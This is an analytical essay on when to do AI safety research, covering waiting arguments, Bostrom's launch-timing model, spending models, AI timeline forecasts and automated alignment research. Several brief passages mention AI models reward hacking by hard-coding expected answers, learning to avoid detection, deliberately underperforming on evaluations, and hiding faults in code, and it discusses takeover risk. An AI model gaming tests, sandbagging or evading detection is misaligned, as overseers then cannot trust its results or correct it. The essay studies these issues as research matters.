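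*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) parodies the period as a conversation in which some people announce that they will design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for a decade and a half, find it pretty hard and give up. Karnofsky's recollection of about 2016 is kinder but similar. He recalls that no AI system was capable enough to be interesting, so researchers theorised, or struggled to devise experiments they might learn something from. He wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and ended it with a "call to vigilance" because he had no action to recommend. He helped to fund alignment research at the time without expecting much from it.

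Training on human feedback is the clearest success of early safety research. Researchers first used it to teach simple behaviours to agents in toy environments, and within a few years it was a standard part of building chatbots. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected it to fail on the company's own chatbot and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But it was also the part of that research that companies had most reason to do themselves. If Christiano is right that they would have adopted it anyway, it is an example of Ord's worry about doing work that others were going to do.

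Researchers did better at naming problems than at solving them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Christiano, Dario Amodei and others, discussed *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to earn its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2025 Karnofsky said that real models do this a lot, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of working them out. One remedy, which he said apparently helps, is to tell a model during training that such tricks are acceptable and tell it in actual use that they are not. Training then rewards the model for doing something it was allowed to do, so it is less likely to learn to disobey. Nobody could have tried this in 2016, because it needs a model that understands what people tell it.

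Methods for supervising very capable AI fared worse. Around 2018 researchers proposed three related methods: debate between AI systems, building a strong supervisor out of many copies of a weaker model, and using AI assistants to help people judge an AI's work. According to Ngo, their inventors turned to training on human feedback as a first step and mostly never took the next one. Companies instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. Ngo quotes Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, recalling that his team struggled for a while to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. So at least part of the problem was that the research came too early.

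The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need a body, if only a virtual one. In 2019, Ngo and two others on DeepMind's safety team worked on training characters in game-like worlds to follow written instructions. Companies then built general AI systems from language models, which have no body. The project's use of human feedback proved useful elsewhere, but its game worlds did not.

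Some people did anticipate what was coming. Christiano had argued that people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, so researchers could start with the methods they already had. He was replying to people who thought no useful work was possible until they knew what powerful AI would look like, and Ngo thinks events have proved him right. In 2019 Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, gave a talk suggesting that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo remembers hardly anyone at the company agreeing except its cofounder Shane Legg. People who guessed right therefore had early access to some of the detail that Hanson thought nobody had, but their colleagues had no reliable way to tell which guess was right.

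Together, these accounts support Ord. Most of the specific early research either addressed the wrong kind of system or needed models that did not yet exist, and the part that companies used most was the part they were most likely to develop themselves. But the accounts have biases. Ngo, for example, is trying to show that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI. Nobody can observe how the 2020s would have gone if the early researchers had waited, either. Some of them went on to lead the later work, and might have had other careers if they had waited.

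### Building the systems to study

Some researchers who wanted better systems to study built them themselves. Anthropic wrote in its first paper, which Ngo quotes, that alignment researchers had once had an excuse for not tackling the problem directly, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation". Ngo points out that Anthropic was building an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than improving the behaviour of an existing one. Amodei had already pushed for larger language models at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values.

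The belief that safety research goes better with advanced systems can therefore become a reason to hurry. Grace lists this among the arguments she has heard against slowing AI down. If the research is best done just before dangerous AI arrives, the best plan may be to get as close to it as possible, then stop and do the research. Hanson proposes only saving resources while others develop the technology, so this conclusion is not his. But some of the knowledge gained by waiting came from work that also brought the danger closer. If the people who wanted better systems had waited for them instead of hurrying, they would have had less to study in 2022 but probably more time to study it.

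### Whether the wait is over

By July 2025 Karnofsky thought the situation had reversed. He had once expected little of alignment research, but now he wanted to "shovel people into it, shovel money into it". His interview lists 39 projects he was excited about, most with a clear goal and a way to tell whether they had worked. For example, researchers can train a model to hide faults in the code it writes, then find out which methods catch it. They can also test whether a model can do badly on an evaluation on purpose.

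That is good evidence for the waiting argument as it applies to the past. Someone who had put $1 million aside in 2016 would have had far better uses for it in 2025. But the same evidence is a reason for her to start spending, because the systems worth studying and the projects with clear feedback that she was waiting for now exist. She could reply that the systems of 2028 will be more informative still, but she could say the same every year until it was too late, so she needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Hanson's rule was to wait until people could see in detail how AI systems do tasks where losing control matters, and for many of those tasks they now can.

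Karnofsky's enthusiasm needs some discounting because he works at Anthropic, which his wife cofounded, and has a large financial stake in it. Clear feedback also shows only that a method works on the models tested, and a well-defined project can still address the wrong risk. He admits that training a model to stop reward hacking may only teach it to avoid detection, though he thinks today's models are unreliable enough that researchers can get some idea of whether this has happened.

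Researchers in 2026 disagree about how much alignment work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Transformer, however, argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates the total effort in person-years and finds the problem harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme. Its author has also become less worried, mainly because of the properties of language models, but guesses that the work is only 10–20%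 done and not on course to be finished in time.

If Garriga-Alonso is right, much of the speculative research of the past decade was unnecessary, and people who stayed out of it lost nothing. If instead the work is 10–20% done and behind schedule, waiting longer would be a mistake. Both views fit the claim that useful research was hard to do in 2014, but they differ on whether there is still useful research to postpone.

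### A windfall once the system exists

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which late research is more productive. Bostrom asks when to launch a superintelligent AI, considering only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, many from diseases that such a system might cure. Each year of delay means more of these deaths, but it also gives safety researchers another year to make the launch less dangerous.

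In the simplest version, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. The best delay in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* measures how fast research reduces the risk. If research removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

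Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting gains so little that, in the model, it is best to launch immediately. At 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. It falls to 3.9 years at 50% a year and to 1.7 years at 90%, because the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only when the danger is great and research is neither very slow nor very fast.

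Bostrom then drops the assumption that research advances at a steady pace. In Phase 1, before the system exists, researchers can study earlier systems and develop theories, but they make only moderate progress because they don't know which design they will have to make safe. Phase 2 begins once developers have the system. Progress is fastest in its first few weeks or months, which he calls a "safety windfall", because researchers can run the real system under restrictions, look for failures while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to help with their own work. Progress then slows but stays fast for about a year. After the easy problems run out, it returns to its Phase 1 pace for several years and then becomes very slow.

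The next table assigns invented rates to these stages. It starts with a 50% risk and shows the risk of launching at the end of each stage, with and without safety research in Phase 1.

| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk with early research | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Windfall | 3 months | 90% | 17% | 28% |
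| Fast progress | 1 year | 50% | 8% | 14% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 5% | 8% |

With these rates, three months of the windfall remove a slightly larger share of the risk than the five years before it. This is Hanson's first premise in numerical form. Bostrom concludes from it that if people could also choose how fast to develop the system, it would often be best to hurry through Phase 1, reach the windfall sooner and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case with five years to go, the best time to launch in the model is after only 1.3 years.

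But the model gives no reason to save safety research for later. Early research still lowers the risk, and the later stages reduce whatever remains. Without early research, the developer has to hold the finished system back for another five years to bring the risk down to the same 8%. Hanson would say that the saved money could speed up the later stages. In this example, the money would have to bring the risk down to 8% instead of 14% within the first 15 months. Bostrom's model can't show whether that is realistic, because its pace of research depends only on the stage, not on spending.

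The pace of research at each stage is also an assumption. Karnofsky's account of how the field changed is some evidence that having real systems to study makes research more productive, but nobody has measured by how much. Bostrom also acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. If developers release a series of steadily more capable systems, each one lets researchers make some quick progress, and work on today's models is partly work on the systems the argument says to wait for. The case for waiting is therefore weaker if progress is gradual, as Hanson expects.

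### Close rivals and little time

So far, events have mostly supported Hanson on competition. He noted in 2022 that the leading systems were similar in ability and improving gradually. Anthropic already had its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and DeepMind was developing a similar one. All three companies made their language models larger and then trained them on human feedback. In 2026 Bostrom finds it unclear who is ahead and estimates any lead at a few months. Ngo, a critic of the AI companies, agrees that progress has been much slower and smoother than Yudkowsky originally predicted.

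Hanson's forecast of the pace looks much worse. He thought AI made up less than 5% of the economy and had "quite a long way to go" before it made a large contribution. According to figures Ngo cites, investment in AI accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds the world's investment in producing oil and gas. These figures measure investment rather than useful output, so they don't refute the forecast. But in their November 2026 update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress by a lot. If they are right, AI will have gone from a minor product to a replacement for those researchers in about five years. Even if many companies made that progress together in small steps,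 it could leave little time to deal with problems as they appeared.

The lead could also widen. Several researchers, including Christiano, take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon improve AI software so quickly that progress no longer depends on building more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this. Karnofsky mentions a common worry that an advantage in AI will reinforce itself until one company pulls far ahead. None of this has happened so far, and such a lead would still emerge less suddenly than in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the company would already be among the largest in the world. But it would remove the competition that Hanson's argument relies on.

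If the companies stay close together, people who have saved their effort for the end have a different problem, because a developer can normally pause to study a finished system only until a rival catches up. Bostrom thinks a rival might agree to stop as well if the danger were very clear. Otherwise, a developer with a three-month lead gets only the windfall. In the table, the risk at that point is still 17%, or 28% if everyone waited for the real system before starting work, and the developer has to choose between launching and being overtaken.

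## Reasons to start early, and the effect of an unknown deadline

Ord thought most specific research should wait, but he didn't want the people who would eventually do it to sit idle. His 2014 essay gives four reasons to spend effort early, and they mostly favour work other than specific research.

One reason to start early is to set the right course. Suppose a group that wants to reduce the risk of human extinction is training specialists in one particular danger, when it would do better to train generalists. If it finds the mistake in the second year of a 30-year effort, it can still put 28 years of work to better use, compared with only ten if it finds the mistake in the twentieth year. Ord counts his own essay as this kind of course-setting work.

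People can also spend early effort on improving their own abilities. Someone who plans to get a degree should usually get it at the start of their career, when they have the most years left to use it. An organisation likewise gains more from becoming efficient or less likely to collapse if it does so early. Ord includes only improvements that last and are easy to maintain.

Growing a movement offers the largest returns to starting early. Ord thought that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits recruit others. A return that large would require the movement to grow by about 17% a year for 30 years. But growth slows once the people easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.

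His last reason is serial depth. Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper until the first is in place, and if a safety problem has many such stages, hiring more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Robin Hanson disagrees, because he thinks solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it. In an online discussion of his view, one reader guessed from experience of software projects that output is proportional to the time spent, but only to the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, ten people working for ten years produce five times as much as a hundred people working for one year, for the same amount of labour. Another reader pointed out that some problems need only a single breakthrough that a small team could make, so doubling the number of independent teams might nearly double the chance that one succeeds.

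Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other reasons. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, far less than the 25-year chains of theoretical work that Nate Soares imagined.

He concluded that people should first build up general resources, such as money, influence and supporters, and do most of the specific research later. General resources remain useful even if the danger differs from what people expected. He still wanted some early research, but mainly for its side benefits. It could help people find out whether a risk was real, win the subject academic respect, and give a new movement something concrete to show donors and recruits. All of this assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The timing matters because growth of 17% a year turns one hour into a hundred over 30 years, but into only 1.6 over three.

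### When waiting pays

Later research is only useful if it comes before the deadline. Suppose an hour of research at some later date will be *k* times as productive as an hour now, and there is a probability *p* that the deadline won't have passed by then. The later hour is worth *k* × *p* hours of research now, so waiting is better if *k* × *p* is more than 1.

Suppose an hour of research will be three times as productive later as it is now. Waiting is then better if the chance that the later research will come in time is above one in three. At a 50% chance, an hour saved for later is worth 1.5 hours now, but at 30% it is worth only 0.9. If later research will be ten times as productive, which Ord thought quite plausible in 2014, waiting is better as long as the chance is above 10%.

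The same condition determines when to stop waiting. If there is a 10% chance that the deadline will pass in the coming year, waiting until next year is worthwhile only if productivity will rise by more than 11%. If the chance is 30%, productivity has to rise by 43%, and if it is 50%, productivity has to double.

The calculation so far treats every hour spent in the same period as equally valuable. But researchers usually do the most promising work first, so each extra hour adds less. Suppose a funder has 100 units of effort to divide between *x* units now and *y* units later, and wants to maximise ln *x* + 1.5 ln *y*. The logarithms represent diminishing returns, and 1.5 is the value of later work from the example above. Under the best plan, the last unit is equally valuable in both periods, so 1/*x* = 1.5/*y*. That gives 40 units now and 60 later. If the value of later work falls from 1.5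 to 0.9, the best plan becomes about 53 now and 47 later. Without diminishing returns, the same change would have switched the funder from saving everything to spending everything now.

This calculation treats early and late research as separate jobs. If they contribute to the same solution, the case for early work is stronger, because early research helps whenever the deadline falls and is the only research available if the deadline comes early. In the example, later research is three times as productive and has a 50% chance of coming in time. If *x* is the effort used now and *y* is the effort saved for later, total research is *x* if the deadline comes early and *x* + 3*y* otherwise. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of that total, the best plan is to use 75 of every 100 units of effort now and save 25, even though the first hour saved is worth 1.5 hours of work now.

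In general, when *k* × *p* is more than 1, the best share to spend now is *k*(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). When it is less than 1, it is best to spend everything now. The logarithm probably exaggerates the case for early work, because it makes having done almost no research look disastrous. If other people are already doing some research, an additional funder has less reason to hurry.

### Extra weight for early arrival

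Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used similar reasoning to decide which scenarios researchers should prepare for. He compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the following 50. At the time, almost everyone thought the later period was much more likely.

Nobody knew even roughly how hard the safety problem was, so he assumed that the chance of solving it would rise with the logarithm of the total work done. On that assumption, an extra year of one person's research raises the chance of success ten times as much if the problem will receive 100 researcher-years in total as it does if the total will be 1,000. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on safety, so each contribution matters more. Only people working today can help in that scenario, whereas many others can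 help if AI comes later.

To compare the value of the two kinds of work, he multiplied three ratios. He collected estimates of each from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and these were the middle answers:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as to come later.
- Work done at the time was 1.5 times as well suited to the early scenario, because people could see more clearly what it would need.
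- The later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total.

Together these make work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable. But his colleagues disagreed widely. Multiplying together the lowest answers to each question gives 0.12, and multiplying together the highest gives 153.

Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each scenario attracts more work and grows exponentially. If someone raises the total so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher, so the benefit depends on how likely each scenario is and how much past work there is to build on, rather than on when AI arrives. His colleagues' middle answer was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the early one, which makes work on the early scenario 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither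 kind of work was vastly better than the other, and weakly favoured doing more for the early scenario.

He suspected that people would also neglect early scenarios for a social reason. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, anyone who spends 20 years preparing for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100. But if a field seems certain that AI is about to arrive and it doesn't, people may stop listening to its warnings.

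Eleven years later, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questioned how much extra weight early scenarios deserve. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. The field has more time to grow in the later scenarios, and effective altruists' resources have grown by 10–25% a year. Preventing an AI takeover also matters more if the future it protects is better. Forethought's two estimators put the value of that future about 30% and 50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because they think a sudden transition makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize control. If they are right, a project that cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

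Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that standard, and should lean towards the early scenario. Funders should lean towards 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. This division of labour is more persuasive than the estimates behind it. One estimator rated the future in the 2027 scenario almost five times as highly as the other did, and both said they could have ranked a different scenario best on another day.

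### A model of how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can spend money on research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or invest it. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is when AGI arrives, and the funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI's arrival goes well.

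A simplified version without influence has three parts:

- Money: *M*′ = *rM* − *x*
- Research: *R*′ = *x*<sup>η</sup>
- Overall chance of success: *U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) / (1 + e<sup>−*l*(*R* − *R*₀)</sup>) d*t*

The funder's money *M* grows at a rate *r* and falls with spending *x*. Spending adds to the stock of research *R*, with diminishing returns because η is below 1. The fraction in the last line is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*. It follows an S-shaped curve, low when there is little research, rising most steeply around *R*₀, and levelling off near 1. The constant *l* sets how steep the curve is. The integral averages this chance over all possible arrival dates, weighted by the probability of each, *p*(*t*).

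The full model has about 40 inputs. Cook and Corlouer start with $4 billion, which at first grows by 20% a year. In the model, doubling research spending produces only 23% more new research, and half of any influence fades in under three years. In the medium-difficulty case, the chance of success is 10% if AGI arrives immediately. Cook chose the inputs and says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more".

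The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year. At medium difficulty, the best plan raised the chance of success, compared with spending a steady 4% a year, by 39% in relative terms if there were even odds of AGI by 2030, and by 15% if the even odds were for 2040.

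A hard problem calls for the fastest spending when AGI is near and the slowest when it is far off, because of the S-shaped curve. A small amount of research on a hard problem achieves almost nothing, so a funder with decades should save until it can afford enough research to reach the steep part of the curve, while a funder with only a few years has to get there at once. For the same reason, a funder with a tenth of the money should save more of it. This is a better argument for waiting than investment returns alone, but it works only if there is enough time.

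Their most surprising result is that if funders will get a "fire alarm", a warning six months ahead that AGI is definitely about to arrive, it is best for them to spend faster beforehand, even though they could save their money until the alarm. Such an alarm also raised the chance of success by 36% in relative terms. Spending faster is probably best because the model assumes money buys very little in an emergency. Doubling the research budget after the alarm produces less than 4% more research, while having more research already makes the last-minute work more productive. If those assumptions are right, people who plan to save until there is a clear warning need to prepare for it by spending earlier.

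The plan also depends on savings being safe. More than half of the wealth behind the model's starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model came out. The money he had already given away had at least paid for some work.

Cook and Corlouer later varied nearly all of the inputs at random. The best constant spending rate was then 4–6% a year, and the best simple plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model in which an earlier arrival date also calls for faster spending, but the best rate never exceeds 5% a year. So the direction of the effect is the same in both models, but its size differs. Spending 35% a year is the best plan only on particular assumptions about difficulty and timing.

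*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes a second version of its model, in which effort goes into building up skills, people and trust that the funder can later use up in a burst of direct work. In this version, the best plan is to make the most intense effort after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The plan can make sense if AGI doesn't arrive in that year and the funder's resources are growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling.

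Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which they consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that safety spending has no effect on when AGI arrives, although they acknowledge that drawing attention to the problem might speed up investment in AI. More research always helps in this model, so it can't be used to show that safety research does more good than harm.

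Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used both versions to estimate how much planning for the wrong date lowers the chance of success. He compared a forecast with even odds of AGI by 2027 to one with even odds by 2039. A funder who went from being certain of the wrong forecast to being certain of the right one could raise the chance of success by roughly 20–45% in relative terms. But changing one's confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.

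### Alexander and Dai on urgency

Spending models assume that early research can achieve something. In 2015 many readers of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, accepted that AI might one day threaten humanity but saw no point in working on it yet. They argued by analogy that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so that German spies couldn't read them.

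Alexander replied that some problems affect such broad classes of minds that people could study them without knowing how future AI would work. For example, people with electrodes implanted in certain parts of the brain may press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. Any system that learns from rewards might likewise seize control of its reward instead of doing its job. He also worried about AI systems that obey their instructions too literally or give in to an absurd threat because the punishment it describes is so large. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible at the time, and about as confident that people should start at once.

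Slate Star Codex gives three reasons not to leave the work to better-informed successors. The first is that their experience might mislead them. Heroin affects rats much as it affects people, but evolution never produced a defence against it, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make pure heroin. In the same way, a flaw in an AI's design might do no harm until the system became clever enough to exploit it. Testing weaker systems would give false confidence, and researchers could foresee the flaw only through theory. The second is that a sudden leap in ability, as in the foom scenario, would leave too little time for testing.

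His last reason, that people should not assume a hard problem will be quick to solve, applies even if neither of those things happens. Philosophers had been arguing about Pascal's Wager, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous rewards, for 345 years without finding a general solution, while surveys at the time put human-level AI about 25 years away. In 1956 a group of leading researchers had expected to make real progress on teaching computers human language in two months.

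Reward hacking in today's models supports Alexander's view that people could identify some problems early, although early theory did little to solve them. The example of Pascal's Wager also weakens the case for starting in 2015, since a puzzle that has gone unsolved for 345 years might easily stay unsolved for another 25. His argument about misleading experience has held up better. Studying today's systems may not help with dangers that appear only in more capable ones, which limits how far *k* can rise.

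Wei Dai gave several reasons for urgency that do not depend on one AI suddenly outpacing the rest of the world. He expected property rights to fail once AI systems became far more capable than people, even if many systems shared the power. Making a system share human values would probably make it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems didn't share those values, systems that did might never catch up. Even if AI systems respected everyone's property, they might come to control nearly all the economy in a time that seemed long to them but short to people. They might also become persuasive enough to change what people value.

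These arguments imply an earlier deadline. If competition makes unsafe systems impossible to displace, it could be too late for safety research to help years before anyone loses their life or property. Anyone who estimates *p* from the date of the eventual catastrophe will then overestimate how long the research can wait. One reader objected that companies have to make their systems controllable anyway, because a system that nobody can control is no use to anyone. That is a good reason to expect developers to solve some of the problem. But Dai was concerned with the harder task of giving AI systems human values, which companies could neglect for longer without losing customers.

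Dai also thought that the safest approaches might require answers to philosophical questions that could take a century to settle. If so, even a clear warning ten years ahead would come too late. Hanson doubted that such philosophy would help much.

### A deadline that may be close

In his March 2026 essay, Ord gave even odds that transformative AI would arrive by 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gave an 80% chance that its arrival was three to 100 years away. In a July interview with Wiblin, he gave the same median date, called the arrival of such AI "the deadline for alignment", and said he couldn't rule out its coming within nine months.

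Other forecasts have moved much more. At the time of Ord's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that AI would match top human experts at nearly all intellectual work by 2030. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass such experts before 2028, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

Their main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a less than 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

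There are good reasons not to treat any of these forecasts as settled. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, though they later raised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo's middle date for AI that could take over coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. METR was also uncertain about its estimate, and would not have been surprised by a speed anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. But the recent changes have all been towards earlier dates, and Ord gave his figures before the November evidence appeared.

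The condition for waiting shows how much depends on these dates. This table treats the arrival of the AI described in each forecast as the deadline:

| Forecast | Research waits until | Chance that it comes in time | Productivity must rise by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | March 2029 | 90% | 1.1 |
| Ord | March 2031 | 80% | 1.25 |
| Ord | 2038 | 50% | 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | January 2028 | 35–65% | 1.5–2.9 |

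If Ord's dates are right, a fairly modest improvement in productivity would justify waiting five years. If the dates from Lifland and colleagues are right, research would have to become about 1.5 to three times as productive in little more than a year to justify waiting. The true deadline could also fall before AI surpasses top experts. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies aren't on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous.

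The condition still leaves out how many other people will be working on the problem. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be less neglected later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. That changes his 2014 advice. An experienced researcher can start useful work on today's systems immediately, while a newly recruited student may need several years of training.

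He thinks some long projects are still worth doing. He had once decided against writing another book because it would take about five years to have much effect, and AI might transform the world first. He now puts the chance of that at only about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best about half the time, even after allowing for AI's arrival. The same could be true of founding an organisation or training students. If the November forecasts are right, however, many of these projects would probably finish too late.

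Long projects also need to suit a world that may be very different. Ord notes that nine years earlier there were no large language models. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, other companies may be in the lead, China may have better chips, and developers may be using another design. Research tied closely to today's models could then lose much of its value, as much of the early work did. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for AI that arrives soon, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be focusing too much on that possibility. He told Wiblin he would rather see different people specialise in different time horizons.

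Someone who can't choose between the forecasts can average them. If they give equal weight to a 90% and a 50% chance that the deadline falls after the start of 2028, they should plan on a 70% chance. If they also expect research to be twice as productive by then, an hour saved is worth 1.4 hours now, so they should save some of their effort. But if they are planning for the whole field, with the diminishing returns described earlier, the best share of effort to spend before 2028 is 2 × 0.3/(2 − 1), or 60%.

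## Waiting for AI systems to do the research

Hanson and Ord expected later researchers to know more and have better tools. The newest argument for waiting is that later researchers will mostly be AI systems. If these systems can soon do far more safety research than people can, anything people do this year may be a tiny part of the total.

AI companies already plan to automate safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and adds that such a system could also work on safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan, in which people use AI agents to collect evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, gradually let the agents do more of the research, and hand over the main responsibility once agents are better than people at every relevant task.

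### How small the human share would be

Suppose the deadline is two years away. For the first 18 months, people do nearly all the research at the field's present pace, completing 1.5 years' worth of work. In the last six months, AI systems work at 50 times that pace and add 25 years' worth. The first 18 months then account for about 6% of the total.

The figure of 50 is invented, and it assumes that nothing holds the AI systems up. In practice they need chips for their experiments. If output rises only with the square root of labour while the number of chips stays the same, 50 times the labour gives about seven times the output. People may also have to check the results. If checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it, a field that does nothing but check can get through ten years' worth of research in a year. Each limit changes the share a great deal:

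| Limit on the last six months | Research done in the last six months | Share done before then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years' worth | 6% |
| Checking takes a tenth as long as doing the research | 5 years' worth | 23% |
| The number of chips is fixed | 3.5 years' worth | 30% |
| Checking takes three-tenths as long | 1.7 years' worth | 47% |

But serial steps limit how much work can be left to AI systems. If a problem takes 20 steps, and each needs a month-long training run that depends on the one before, AI systems can finish only six steps in the last six months, however many copies are running, so people have to finish the other 14 first.

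Even without these limits, early work has some value as insurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI labour arrives too late or is unusable, leaving only two years' worth of human research. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of total research, an extra unit of work today is worth 1/26.5 if usable AI labour arrives in time and 1/2 if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these are about 0.034 and 0.05, so the unlikely case supplies about 60% of the expected value. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all the research still has a good reason to work on things that would help if it doesn't.

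The AI labour in this example also arrives whether or not people work in the meantime. If people do only a small share of the research, that is a reason to expect little from their work this year, but it is a reason to wait only if they can save something, such as money, that will be more useful later.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

METR, the evaluation organisation, tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. To measure task length, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6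 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Another year at that pace would bring the horizon to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any 27-hour job half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee, rather than someone who knows the project well, could do in two hours. The trend is more certain than the horizon lengths. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times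 too long or too short.

In a November 2026 follow-up to its earlier post, OpenAI reported how well its agents do work that its own researchers give them. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour. But people still chose what to work on, and had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

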